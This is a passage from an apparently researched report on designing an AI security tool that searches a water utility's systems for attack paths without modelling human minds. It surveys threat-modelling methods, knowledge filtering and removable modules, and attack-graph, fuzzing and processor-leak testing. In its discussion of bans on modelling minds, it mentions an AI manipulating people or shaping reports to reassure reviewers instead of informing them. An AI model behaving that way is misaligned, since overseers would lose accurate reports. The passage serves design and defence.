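The method can wait so long because it mainly considers what happens when a device fails, whatever the cause. Kertzner and colleagues do include devices that fail to perform as intended, but a single rating for the chlorine controller would still merge two different losses. The controller could let germs through by not dosing or poison people by overdosing, and these failures need different remedies.

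STPA-Sec (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security) handles this better because it examines commands as well as devices. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, adapted it from a method for preventing accidents. A team of security, operations and subject experts works down from the losses. INCOSE (2021), a presentation at a systems engineering symposium, lays out the steps roughly as follows:

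1. State the system's purpose, the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to each loss.
2. Turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "the dose must never exceed the safe limit".
3. Draw the control structure, showing who or what commands each part and what information comes back.
4. Check each command for ways it could cause a hazard. "Add chlorine" can do so if the controller fails to send it, sends it at the wrong time or keeps it going too long.
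5. Work out the scenarios that could lead to such a command.

The analysis produces a set of constraints for the design to enforce and scenarios that would violate them. Attackers enter the analysis at the fifth step, where a broken sensor and a forged reading can produce the same bad command. Young and Leveson wanted to shift attention from the threat to the structure that let the system become vulnerable. But the accident method gives no guidance on finding deliberate causes, so the team must supply its own knowledge of what attackers can do, and perhaps of what they want. The focus on control suits chlorine better than billing records, since a thief can copy the records while every pump and sensor behaves correctly. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, a study of software updates for vehicles, also criticizes the method for neglecting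 matters other than safety.

A mind-blind AI would have trouble with the human operators that a control structure usually includes. Analysts ask what an operator would have to believe to give a dangerous command, but the AI could represent an operator only as a fixed rule, such as "raise the dose when the screen shows too little chlorine".

CCE brings attackers in from the start, but at first only as a list of abilities. The team assumes an attacker who already has every password, understands the equipment and can get any tool or expertise the job requires. It deliberately sets aside whether anyone intends to attack. The work then has four phases:

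1. The team sets a threshold for unacceptable harm (the guide's example is a transmission outage that costs more than $1 million to repair), lists events that would cross it, discards those that nobody could cause by computer, and scores the rest.
2. For the worst events, it maps the systems, suppliers and documents involved.
3. It writes attack scenarios from the attacker's viewpoint and looks for choke points that many routes share.
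4. It tries to make the event impossible. Where it can't, it looks for ways to detect an attack, make it more expensive or recover faster.

The guide illustrates the fourth phase with a storage tank that a hacker could overfill. A separate float switch that physically cuts power to the pump prevents any hacker from doing this by computer alone. In phase three, the guide advises teams to keep to the most plausible scenarios so that they don't get lost in countless possibilities. That is sensible for a group of people, but an AI that can examine far more scenarios needs the advice less.

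Motives still enter CCE in several places. The threshold in phase one combines harm the organisation can't bear with harm adversaries would aim for. In phase four, teams consider which techniques real attackers have used and which equipment is known to interest them. A less obvious place is the confidence criterion, which is part of the consequence score. It covers whether the owner could trust the restored system, which is in doubt partly because an attacker might come back. In the turbine example, the team scored it 3 out of 5 even though the event was an accident, reasoning that managers would have to assume a compromise until investigators had finished. Idaho National Laboratory calls CCE a "think like the adversary" approach.

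### How official lists have fared

The US government's first attempt to list the country's valuable assets went badly. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started its National Asset Database with 160 assets in 2003, and by January 2006, after two requests to the states for entries, it had 77,069. DHS Office of Inspector General's *Progress in Developing the National Asset Database* (2006) cites entries such as Old MacDonald's petting zoo, Amish Country Popcorn, the Mule Day Parade and a beach at the end of a street. Indiana had the most assets of any state, about 50% more than New York. New York listed 739 subway stations separately, while California listed the Bay Area's rail system as one item.

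DHS replied that people had misunderstood the database. Stephan, the DHS official in charge of infrastructure protection, called it a first step towards a "phonebook" of facilities, not a list of the most critical ones. This is a fair defence of including the popcorn factory, since an inventory can be longer than a list of priorities. An irrelevant entry would mostly waste computing time for an AI searching from loss states. But the DHS Office of Inspector General pointed out that staff would have to filter out the same useless entries for every analysis. The defence also doesn't cover the inconsistent subway entries. If a ranking adds up asset values, one system entered as 739 items may count for far more than a similar system entered as one.

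The states were asked for what was valuable, but they were also guessing what terrorists might attack. DHS officials wanted to keep any asset that could be a terrorist target, and the inspectors thought that states that had pursued every potential target might have submitted things of no national significance.

DHS also developed a shorter list, the National Critical Infrastructure Prioritization Program. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, found that in 2009 DHS had based the list entirely on consequences. DHS then made exceptions, including one for infrastructure that had received a specific, credible threat but didn't otherwise qualify. At the time of the report, DHS had not validated the approach.

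By May 2021 the list had 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top tier, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022). An asset reaches the top tier if its loss would cross set thresholds in at least two of four categories: deaths, economic loss, length of mass evacuation and damage to national security. In principle, an asset whose loss would kill a huge number of people but cross no other threshold would not qualify. Nine of the 12 officials the auditors interviewed at CISA, which runs the list, questioned its relevance and usefulness, as did all 10 infrastructure stakeholders. One CISA adviser called the estimates of consequences "a total guess". States also had a reason to nominate borderline assets, because a federal grant formula uses the number of assets on the list.

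The specific failures in GAO's report seem to be mostly failures to combine losses properly, although its recommendation that the priorities better reflect current threats such as cyberattacks sounds like an argument for modelling attackers. Before a hurricane in 2017, where no attacker was involved, water officials found the list useless because it ignored the dependence of listed assets, such as a major hospital, on unlisted water systems. CISA officials also noted that losing one large transformer might not cross the thresholds, while losing many through a shared flaw could be a national disaster. A planner can see this by knowing what an attacker could do with the flaw, without knowing why anyone would. In 2019 CISA turned to a framework of 55 national functions, such as "supply water", and began breaking each into systems and assets, much as Crown Jewels Analysis does. Most of the stakeholders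 the auditors interviewed were not involved in the framework, did not know about it or were unclear about its goals.

The electricity grid has a narrower scheme that seems to work better. CIP-014 is a physical security standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability rules for the grid. Under CIP-014-3, the version that took effect in June 2022, owners of large high-voltage substations first run power-flow studies to identify any substation whose loss could cause instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading failures in the wider grid. An independent party checks the results. The threat evaluation comes after that and covers only the critical sites, using the history of attacks on similar ones and warnings from law enforcement. Nobody has to guess how important a substation is, because a computer can calculate whether its failure would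 cascade.

People still have to decide whose losses count. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off power to about 45,000 customers. The outage was a serious loss for them, but it was not a cascading failure of the grid. Federal regulators asked NERC to review the standard. In 2023, NERC found no evidence that wider criteria would identify more critical substations, but it found that owners were carrying out their studies inconsistently and then began work on a revision. NERC's conclusion about the criteria is reasonable if the loss to avoid is the collapse of the grid, but residents of Moore County might have defined the loss to avoid differently.

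### What attackers value and defenders don't

Attackers may want things that no defender would list as assets. In 2018 the security company Radiflow reported finding cryptocurrency-mining software on the control network of a European water utility, put there by someone who wanted processor time. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices and used them to flood other people's websites with traffic, while the devices mostly kept working for their owners. In November 2023 a group that the US government linked to Iran defaced a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, because an Israeli company had made it, a detail the authority's managers would be unlikely to include in a list of assets.

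This gap matters less to the search than these cases suggest, because the AI will report even a worthless device if it is a step toward a loss state. The controller in Aliquippa helped regulate water pressure, so a search for ways to lose pressure could have found it without anyone knowing about the group's politics. The search misses attacks like the mining and Mirai, which end in something the owner doesn't count as a loss.

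Listing harms to others as losses can close much of this part of the gap. The utility could declare a loss whenever one of its devices sends more than a set amount of traffic to an address that isn't on an approved list. More generally, Winstead and colleagues say that a secure system should do what it is intended to do and nothing else. If the utility treats every unauthorised use of its equipment as a loss, it covers stolen processor time, storage and network capacity without having to guess who might want them. But someone has to write down what is authorised, and attackers can misuse authorised channels. A maintenance program with permission to contact its manufacturer could send stolen data to anyone who had broken into the manufacturer's server.

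Valuing these losses is harder. A hijacked camera that mines cryptocurrency uses a little of the utility's electricity, but the same camera could help knock a hospital's systems offline. The harm depends on what the hijacker does, so the managers must either guess or assume the worst. They also have little incentive to choose a high value, because the harm falls on strangers. A low value will shift protection away from the cameras at the allocation stage. A regulator could set the value instead, but would be just as uncertain about what hijackers will do.

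Symbols are a partly different case. The DHS Office of Inspector General cites the symbolic value of the Statue of Liberty as something people can measure only subjectively. Still, Americans can say how much its loss would hurt them, and terrorists who want to hurt Americans would probably choose it for much the same reason. The defender's values are a fairly good guide to what attackers will target if they want the defender to suffer, but a poor guide if they gain something unrelated to that suffering, such as processor time, or have symbols of their own, as in Aliquippa.

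The official lists suggest that people do guess at attackers when they are asked only about value. The utility could test for this by having its managers rate each loss twice, once assuming lightning caused it and once assuming a saboteur did. Some differences would be legitimate, since a saboteur may deliberately strike again. Others would be guesses about likelihood. If a manager raises the hydrants from 60 to 80 because an arsonist would target them first, the asset value now includes a prediction about attackers. The people who do the ranking see only the 80, so they can't remove the prediction.

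## Keeping the searching AI from modelling minds

A manager's guess about arsonists can distort the ranking, but it never reaches the search. The AI may still have its own assumptions about people, because an ordinary language model has learned from millions of documents about burglars, spies and careless programmers. This can affect its search even if the utility includes no attacker. How hard that is to prevent depends on what the builders mean by a ban on modelling minds.

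### Four versions of the ban

From weakest to strongest, the builders could adopt:

1. A profile ban. Nobody describes attackers' aims or habits in the AI's instructions, though it may know about them from training.
2. A data ban. The builders train the AI without material about people.
3. A representation ban. Nothing inside the AI stands for anyone's beliefs or goals, whatever data it learned from.
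4. An ability ban. The AI could not form such a representation even with new data and a task that rewarded it.

The reasons for wanting a mind-blind AI call for different versions:

| Concern | Weakest ban that would address it |
|---|---|
| The utility steers the search towards a favourite suspect | Profile |
| An AI with a reversed objective knows what people care about | Data |
| Reports reassure the reviewers instead of informing them | Representation |
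| The AI manipulates people | Ability |
| The AI simulates a person in enough detail to wrong them | Ability, for detailed models only |
| The AI reasons about distant superintelligences | Ability |

The utility could adopt the profile ban today, but the ban addresses none of the concerns that led people to propose mind-blind AI. A data ban isn't enough for Kumar and Garrabrant's independent audit, because an AI that keeps learning from its reviewers' feedback can learn what they approve of. Preventing manipulation requires the strongest version of the restriction if, as they thought, an accurate model of people is only a small design change away from a manipulator, because an AI that could easily build such a model would be only slightly further away. The last concern has little to do with data about people, since a good enough reasoner might work out from mathematics alone that other agents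 probably exist.

### Starting from an empty learner

An early plan for a data ban comes from Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*. MDL stands for minimum description length, the length of the shortest description of something. Drexler imagined a time when AI systems can already rewrite and improve other AI systems. Builders would ask one of them for the smallest possible system that could still learn well:

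Improve(initial AI, initial AI, smallest that passes the learning tests) → distilled AI.

Facts take up space and are easy to teach later, so the distilled AI should contain very few of them. In Drexler's example, a system without vocabulary can't guess whether the people outside use English, Chinese or Klingon. In what Drexler calls knowledge metering, the builders would then teach each copy of this AI one narrow subject, using material they had checked. They would also restart each copy from a saved state after every task, so that it kept nothing it had learned from the task.

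Drexler's sketch of an engineering system would suit the utility fairly well. An outer program discusses requirements with users in words and diagrams, a second program turns those requirements into a formal physical description, and specialized inner programs generate and test designs without dealing with people. At the water plant, the outer program would help the managers write loss states, and the inner programs would search for attack paths. The outer program would need some model of its users, so the ban on modelling minds would apply only to the inner programs. Drexler warned that safe components can still add up to a risky system.

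The plan came with no experiments, and Drexler pointed out two weaknesses that matter here. It can be extraordinarily hard to judge how much an AI could infer from scraps of informal knowledge about the world, and the tasks themselves can contain such scraps. Restarting the AI stops them from accumulating across tasks, but it doesn't help much when a single task includes all of a plant's control software, which many people wrote over many years.

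### Filtering the training data

Builders today can delete documents before training, although they can't distil a superintelligent learner. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. The strictest filter deleted every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. A gentler version passed some of these documents to a small classifier, which decided which to keep. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

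The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about dangerous biology, with no measured loss of unrelated skills. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, the models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

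However, the filtered models could still use dangerous facts in a passage they were given. Another technique, which scrambles a model's internal processing of unwanted material, largely prevented this, but nothing the team tried worked against further training and a supplied passage together. The utility would therefore need a profile ban alongside any data ban. An AI trained without any material about people might still learn something from a contractor's angry email among the plant documents.

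Filtering may not work as well for minds, for a more basic reason. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works on scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents. They contrast this with tendencies such as toxicity, which filtering seems not to remove reliably. Material about beliefs and goals is spread across many kinds of text, including novels, news, court records, recipes that list beginners' mistakes, and nearly every email. A list of suspicious terms would have to include "wants", "thinks" and "forgot". The remaining text would be mostly mathematics, physics and code, as in Hubinger's STEM AI, and the builders would lose most of the text that makes language models useful.

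The Chinese company Moonshot had trouble removing even a much narrower skill. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model, and promised to publish the model's parameters by 4 November. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported that the company had removed cyber-related material from the training text and practice tasks but kept general coding. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's test, which used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained with the cyber-related material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

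The older Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Training without the removals therefore raised the score by 57 points, and the removals prevented less than 10 points of that gain, or about a sixth. A description more favorable to Moonshot is that the removals doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. Moonshot may also have filtered too late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking. Filtering from the beginning, as O'Brien and colleagues did, might have removed more.

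The result is discouraging for efforts to filter out the modelling of minds, which probably has far more sources than hacking does, but it is rather encouraging for the search. According to Maier, the hacking skill came with broad coding data, without anyone setting out to teach it. If so, an AI that has never read about real attackers may still be very good at finding ways in.

### Confining knowledge to parts that can be removed

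Instead of deleting data, builders can try to control where a network stores what it learns. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, a list of small adjustments to the parameters that would reduce the error on that example. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies these adjustments by masks that depend on the data. A mask of 1 lets an adjustment through and a mask of 0 blocks it, so the builders decide which part of the network learns from which examples.

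Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built removable modules this way. Each layer of their network has a large core and several small modules, one for each restricted subject. The layer's output is

h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in),

where h_in is the input, E₁ is the core, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and each mᵢ is 1 or 0. The core is always on. During training, a text on virology always updates the virology module and updates the core only some of the time, half the time in the main experiment. Afterwards, setting the module's mᵢ to 0 removes most of what the network learned about virology.

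The researchers measured the results with a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training compute that would produce the same prediction error. In a small test on children's stories, they gave four of the 48 topics a module each, then switched off either three of the modules or all four. The ratio for general performance was 0.94, against 0.96 for models trained on filtered data, so both methods slightly reduced general performance. On one of the removed topics, the ratio fell to 0.61 with modules switched off and 0.65 with filtering. A larger model, with 800 million parameters, had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. It did nearly as well on general text as a model trained normally on all the data, and switching off a module worked about as well as filtering. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*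 points out that four modules give 16 possible models from one training run. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used the method in any of its Claude models.

To make a mind-blind security tool, the builders would keep the cybersecurity module and remove the one for people. Labelling would be a problem, because nobody can mark every sentence that involves somebody's beliefs. Roland and colleagues got an encouraging result when they labelled only half the training data. The ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. They think that once a module has specialised, it also absorbs much of what the network learns from similar unlabelled text.

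Size is a harder problem, because the four restricted subjects together made up only 1% as much text as the core, while people are in most of what people write. Removing a topic is also far from removing minds. In the stories experiment, a network that has lost "Alien Encounters" and the three other restricted topics has still trained on 44 kinds of children's story, presumably full of characters who want things and make mistakes. Both Roland and colleagues and Anthropic warn that some abilities may be too entangled with general ones for any method to separate. The largest model they tried had 5 billion parameters, and they measured prediction error, not performance on real tasks.

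### Looking for the part that models minds

If a trained network had a distinct part for modelling minds, builders could remove it. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others "theory of mind", and often test it with stories about false beliefs. In one, Sam finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. Someone who understands the story knows that Sam, who has read only the label, expects chocolate.

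Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the parameters that theory-of-mind answers depend on. They estimated how much each parameter mattered by averaging the square of its gradient over a set of theory-of-mind examples. They then took the most sensitive parameters, excluded those that also mattered for ordinary text, and overwrote the rest with an average value. Changing as little as 0.001% of the parameters substantially degraded theory of mind. In a model with eight billion parameters, that would be about 80,000 of them.

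This may not give the builders what they need, because the changed models also got worse at reproducing their input, and most did worse on a broad exam of general knowledge. The sensitive parameters were tied to the mechanism that tracks word positions. Wu and colleagues found no comparable set in models without that mechanism, and one of those models improved on the theory-of-mind tasks after the change. They had probably found something that false-belief stories rely on, such as keeping track of who saw what and when, rather than a separate model of minds.

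The ability to model minds may also be linked to the ability to read. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested 48 language models on theory of mind and on pragmatics, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Scores on the two were correlated (r = 0.68). This could be because larger models tend to be better at everything, but after controlling for size, theory-of-mind scores still predicted pragmatics better than scores on general language tests did. Experiments on the models' internal activity gave suggestive evidence that the two abilities share mechanisms.

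If they do, a representation ban would make the AI less able to read the utility's documents. Suppose a manual states that operators "should not normally need to open valve 12 by hand". An engineer will understand that operators can open it by hand, and that somebody probably has. If the AI misses this, a person has to write it down as a formal rule. So the representation ban looks most feasible for something like Drexler's inner specialists, which would receive drawings and code in a formal notation and never read a manual.

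### The people in the code

Even formal material contains traces of the people who wrote it. A comment in the chlorine controller's software might read "skip limit check until commissioning is over", which suggests that the programmer meant to put the check back. A variable called daily_max shows what someone thought the number was for. Compiling a program removes the comments and often many of the names, but it leaves the mistakes, and programmers repeat their mistakes. If one routine fails to check for negative numbers, the same programmer's other routines are a good place to search.

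Using such a pattern may or may not amount to modelling a mind. "Routines written in this style often lack a check" could be a regularity like "pipes of this age often leak", while "this programmer was in a hurry" is a claim about a person. A neural network might represent both with the same set of numbers, and builders who found those numbers would have trouble telling which of the two they represented.

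Interfaces contain many similar clues. The control screen might ask for confirmation before a large change in dose because operators mistype. It might also lock an account after five wrong passwords because honest users forget theirs but rarely need more than five tries. An AI can analyse both features as plain rules. But to judge whether operators click "confirm" without reading the message, it needs a model of operators or a figure from someone who has such a model.

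Logic flaws are probably the hardest case. In a logic flaw, the program does exactly what its code specifies, but not what the designer intended. Suppose the billing program accepts negative meter readings and pays the customer a refund. An electricity company might want this for customers who feed solar power back into the grid, but a water company almost certainly doesn't, since its customers don't supply water. The code could be identical in both companies, so whether it is flawed depends on its intended purpose. If the managers have declared "a refund larger than the customer has ever paid" a loss state, the AI can find the flaw without inferring intent, and the same is true of some other checks. Otherwise, the AI has to work out what the designer wanted.

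Banning the ability to model minds causes problems even when the code involves no people. To find an attack that raises the chlorine dose and fools the alarm, the AI must represent both the real chlorine level and the level the alarm has on record. The test in which Sam believes a bag of popcorn contains chocolate has the same structure. Neuroscientists distinguish the two cases in people by comparing brain activity during stories about false beliefs with activity during stories about pictures that contain false information. But an AI that can track what each device has on record, and what the device will do as a result, already has much of what it needs to track what a person believes. Removing its ability to track devices this way would ruin it as a security tool.

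### Testing for attackers, programmers and users

The builders may have to settle for banning some models of people and allowing others. Besides modelling attackers' motives, the AI could model programmers to predict where the mistakes are, and users to predict what operators will do at the screen. Programmer models seem the most useful for the search and the least likely to bring in guesses about motive. But if the utility's own engineers wrote the software and also review the AI's reports, a model of the programmers is also a model of the reviewers, which the audit argument was meant to exclude.

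Testers can test for each kind of model by changing something that should matter only to an AI that has it, and seeing whether the search results change. The results will vary somewhat anyway, so the testers should first run the search several times on unchanged files to measure that variation.

To check for a model of attackers, the testers could add a fact that affects motives but not abilities, such as a news story about a group that hates the controller's manufacturer. An AI with no attacker model should report the same attack paths and spend its time on the same parts of the plant. To check for a model of programmers, they could strip the comments, scramble the names, or attach "checked by the safety team" to a routine with a known flaw, without changing what the program does. If the AI then misses flaws it used to find, it was relying on what the programmer seemed to know or intend.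 To check for a model of users, they could swap the labels on the "confirm" and "cancel" buttons without changing what each button does. A person would see a new danger, but an AI that treats operators as fixed rules, with no rule about labels, would not. To check for a model of reviewers, they could tell the AI that its report will go to a strict engineer or to a lenient one.

These tests show only whether the AI used a model of people when tested. To find out whether it could build one, the builders would have to train a copy on text about people and see how soon it passes false-belief tests. The result would depend on the amount of text. Roland and colleagues tried to restore removed subjects with about half a million tokens each, while O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much. Roland and colleagues expect even a model trained on filtered text to partly recover what it lacks,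 given enough data or computation. The builders could therefore report how much retraining the copy went through without passing the tests, but not that their AI was unable to model minds.

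## Searching software for ways in

A search for attack paths needs a start state, a list of permitted actions, a loss state and a check for whether the search has reached it. None of these has to mention a person. At the water utility, the start state might be an outsider with an internet connection and every machine on its normal settings. The actions are whatever the network and software allow, and the loss state might be an overdose of chlorine.

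Sheyner and Wing, in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, write such a system as M = (S, τ, s₀). S is the set of possible states, s₀ is the start state, and τ is the set of all pairs (s, s′) where a single action leads from s to s′. If L is the set of loss states, an attack path is a sequence s₀, s₁, …, sₙ in which each step is in τ and sₙ is in L.

The simplest search keeps a list of the states it has reached, tries every action from each one, and adds any new state to the list. If the list stops growing and contains no loss state, there is no attack path. Real programs have far too many states for this, and each of the main methods handles this problem differently.

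### Random inputs, algebra and counterexamples

Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs:

1. Start with a few valid inputs, such as video files for a video player.
2. Change some of the bytes at random and run the program.
3. If the run reaches code that no earlier run reached, keep that input and change it further.
4. If the program crashes or an error detector reports something, save the input.

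As Böhme and Cadar (2020) explain in *Fuzzing*, the third step lets the fuzzer work gradually deeper into the code. The fourth relies on sanitizers, tools that insert extra checks into the program. AddressSanitizer, a widely used one, stops the program when it reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved, or uses memory it has already given back. Attackers can sometimes use these errors to read secrets or take control of the program. Almost no program should make these errors, so AddressSanitizer works without anyone explaining what the program is for.

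Random changes rarely meet exact conditions. Suppose a faulty routine runs only if a 32-bit number *x* in the input satisfies 3x + 7 = 1,000,000. A random *x* will succeed about once in 4.3 billion tries. Symbolic execution instead treats *x* as an unknown, collects the conditions along one route through the program, and passes them to an equation solver, which returns x = 333,331. The difficulty is the number of routes, because forty yes-or-no decisions in a row can produce 2⁴⁰ of them, about a trillion, and loops add more.

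Model checking starts from a finite model of the system and a rule that the system should obey. The checker either proves that every reachable state obeys the rule or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that breaks the rule. Jha, Sheyner and Wing used model checking to find attacks. If the rule is that no intruder ever controls a certain machine, a counterexample is an attack path.

### Chaining flaws across a network

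An attack graph collects all the paths to a loss state, including those that combine several flaws on different machines. Here is a small one for the utility:

| Machine | Accepts connections from | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Billing portal | Internet | Flaw A gives control of the machine |
| File server | Billing portal | Flaw B gives control of the machine |
| Maintenance server | Internet, file server | Flaw C gives control of the machine |
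| Chlorine controller | Maintenance server | Obeys any command it receives |

Two rules are enough. Someone who controls a machine can connect to whatever accepts connections from it, and someone who can connect to a machine can use its weakness. Starting from the internet, the search goes as follows:

1. The outsider can take over the billing portal through flaw A and the maintenance server through flaw C.
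2. From the portal, the outsider can take over the file server through flaw B. From the maintenance server, the outsider can set any chlorine dose, which is a loss state.
3. From the file server, the outsider can reach the maintenance server, which the list already contains. Nothing new turns up, so the search stops.

The graph has two routes to the overdose. One goes straight through the maintenance server, and the other goes through the portal and the file server first. Blocking connections from the internet to the maintenance server closes only the shorter route. Repairing flaw C closes both, as does a hard limit on the dose inside the controller. The limit would also help if the maintenance server had another, unknown flaw.

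Sheyner and Wing's software does this automatically. One of their examples, a network of a few machines, produced a graph with 362 states. Removing one of the intruder's possible actions cut it to 213, and removing another cut it to 66. The software also found a single action whose removal would close every path. Finding the smallest set of actions whose removal would do this is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every large case, so the software computes a good approximation.

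Their model makes some assumptions about an intruder's motives. To keep the graph small, they disabled actions that an intruder would have "no logical reason" to take, such as attacking a web server that the intruder already controls. They acknowledge that this rules out using an action for its side effects. In their model, the attack on the web server also stops the web service, which an intruder might want to do.

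Size was a bigger problem. *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen) reports that Sheyner's tool ran into an exponential explosion on networks of moderate size. If an attacker either controls or doesn't control each of *n* machines, there are 2ⁿ combinations to consider. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) avoided most of this by assuming that gaining access to one machine never makes it harder to attack another. A program can then accumulate facts of the form "the attacker can control machine 7", of which there are only *n*. The analyzer, also called MulVAL, took 15.8 seconds to process an artificial network of 2,000 machines on an ordinary PC of the time. The assumption isn't always true, since an attack may crash a machine that the attacker needs later, but the resulting error is to report a path that doesn't work, which is better than missing a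 real one.

MulVAL works out everything an attacker could access before it compares the results with the owner's policy, so even the loss states don't influence the search. Its assumptions about people come from the facts and rules it is given. On a real network with about 700 users, it found four known flaws on the workstations, only one of which led to a policy violation. Only someone with an account on the machines could exploit the other three. The administrators trusted their users, so they could leave those flaws alone and avoid restarting the machines. That trust is a judgement about motive, but MulVAL represents it as one line stating who is malicious. MulVAL also treats users' behaviour as fixed, as a mind-blind AI would, through a rule that if an attacker can alter a user's programs, the user will eventually run one.

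The analyzer can also add imaginary flaws to see whether the network would survive them. For 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of program, Ou and his co-authors found that the analyzer took 12 seconds to test every possible single flaw and 273 seconds to test every pair. This method seems well suited to the mind-blind design because it prepares for undiscovered flaws without predicting who will find them.

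### Testing a processor against a contract

Some hardware flaws can be described with almost no mention of an attacker. Modern processors save time by predicting the outcome of a program's next decision and working ahead. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work can leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory. Another program may be able to detect these traces, for instance by timing its own use of memory. This is how the Spectre flaws leak secrets.

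Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues (2021), in *Revizor*, tested Intel processors against contracts that state what information a processor may reveal. A processor complies if, for every program P, every pair of inputs D and D′, and every initial internal condition C of the processor,

Contract(P, D) = Contract(P, D′) ⟹ Attack(P, D, C) = Attack(P, D′, C).

Contract is the information the processor is allowed to reveal, and Attack is the set of traces someone can measure on the real chip. If two inputs should look the same according to Contract, their measured traces must match.

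Suppose a program looks up entry *x* in one table and then, only if *y* is below 10, looks up entry *y* in a second table. The contract lets the processor reveal which entries the program properly looks up. The testers run the program with x = 10 and y = 20, then with x = 10 and y = 30. Neither run should read the second table, so the contract treats the runs as identical. But if the processor wrongly predicts that *y* is below 10, it fetches entry 20 in the first run and entry 30 in the second. The traces differ, so the chip has leaked information about *y*.

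Revizor generates random programs and inputs, then looks for pairs of inputs that should look the same according to the contract but that the chip handles in observably different ways. It compares the contract's predictions for the two inputs with each other, and does the same with the chip's measured behavior, so it doesn't need a description of the chip's secret internal design. On a desktop PC, it found several known types of leak in under two hours on average. It also found some new variants. Oleksenko and colleagues explain that the search is easier than it looks because a leak shows up in many programs, and finding one of them is enough.

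A later version tests the barriers between virtual machines, the operating system and ordinary programs. Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025), in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, ran it on six Intel and AMD processors for a total of 88 machine-days. It found four new leaks and raised only two false alarms.

The Attack function has no goals or plans, but someone still has to decide what it measures. *SoK* (2026), a survey of hardware fuzzing, notes that checking for leaks through other parts of a processor would require people to write a new model by hand. The 2025 version of Revizor also needs people to specify which parts of the system are hostile and which need protection. These specifications describe abilities and position, so a mind-blind AI could use them, but it would not look for leaks through a channel nobody had listed.

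### Exhaustive within a model

The attack graphs that Sheyner and Wing call exhaustive include every attack possible in the model, but the model contains only the machines, connections and flaws that someone has listed. If the utility's scanner misses flaw B, the graph will not contain the longer route to the controller. Sheyner and Wing warn that an administrator who relies only on an external scanner can miss important attacks.

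A better checker can't remove this limit entirely. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. A flaw placed after a program's last step can be reached only if the program finishes. A tool that found every reachable flaw in every program, with no false alarms, could therefore be used to determine which programs finish, which Turing proved impossible. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) connects this result on the halting problem with the practical search for flaws.

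Turing's proof is about machines with unlimited memory, while real computers have a finite number of states. There are still usually too many states to check, because a single kilobyte of memory can hold 2⁸¹⁹² patterns, a number with more than 2,400 digits. In practice, tools limit the size of the model, raise some false alarms or miss some flaws.

*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) measured how quickly the returns from fuzzing diminish, using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same flaws. But finding each additional flaw in a fixed amount of time required multiplying the number of machines. On a set of 25 programs with known flaws, a straight line relating the number of additional flaws to the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 97% of the variation.

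Their illustration starts with 25,000 machines that have stopped finding anything. It assumes that 2.5 million machines, 100 times as many, would find five new critical flaws in a month. After the owner fixes those, an attacker running the same fuzzer on 250 million machines would find at most five more. At that rate, each new flaw takes about 2.5 times as many machines as the one before, since 2.5⁵ is roughly 100.

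This pattern makes sense if some flaws are much harder to trigger than others. A fuzzer that tries *n* inputs mostly finds flaws that at least one input in *n* triggers. Doubling *n* adds only the flaws that an input has between a 1/(2n) and 1/n chance of triggering. If each such halving of the chance covers about the same number of flaws, each doubling finds about the same number of new ones.

Böhme and Falk estimated the results for millions of machines by rescaling the timings of smaller runs. They assumed that the machines could cooperate without overhead, so a real search would need more computing than they estimated. Their result is good news for a utility whose attackers use the same fuzzer, because the attackers would learn little by repeating the utility's search. It is less reassuring if the attackers search differently, since a flaw that random inputs almost never trigger may be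 easy to find by reading the code.

### What AI search finds now

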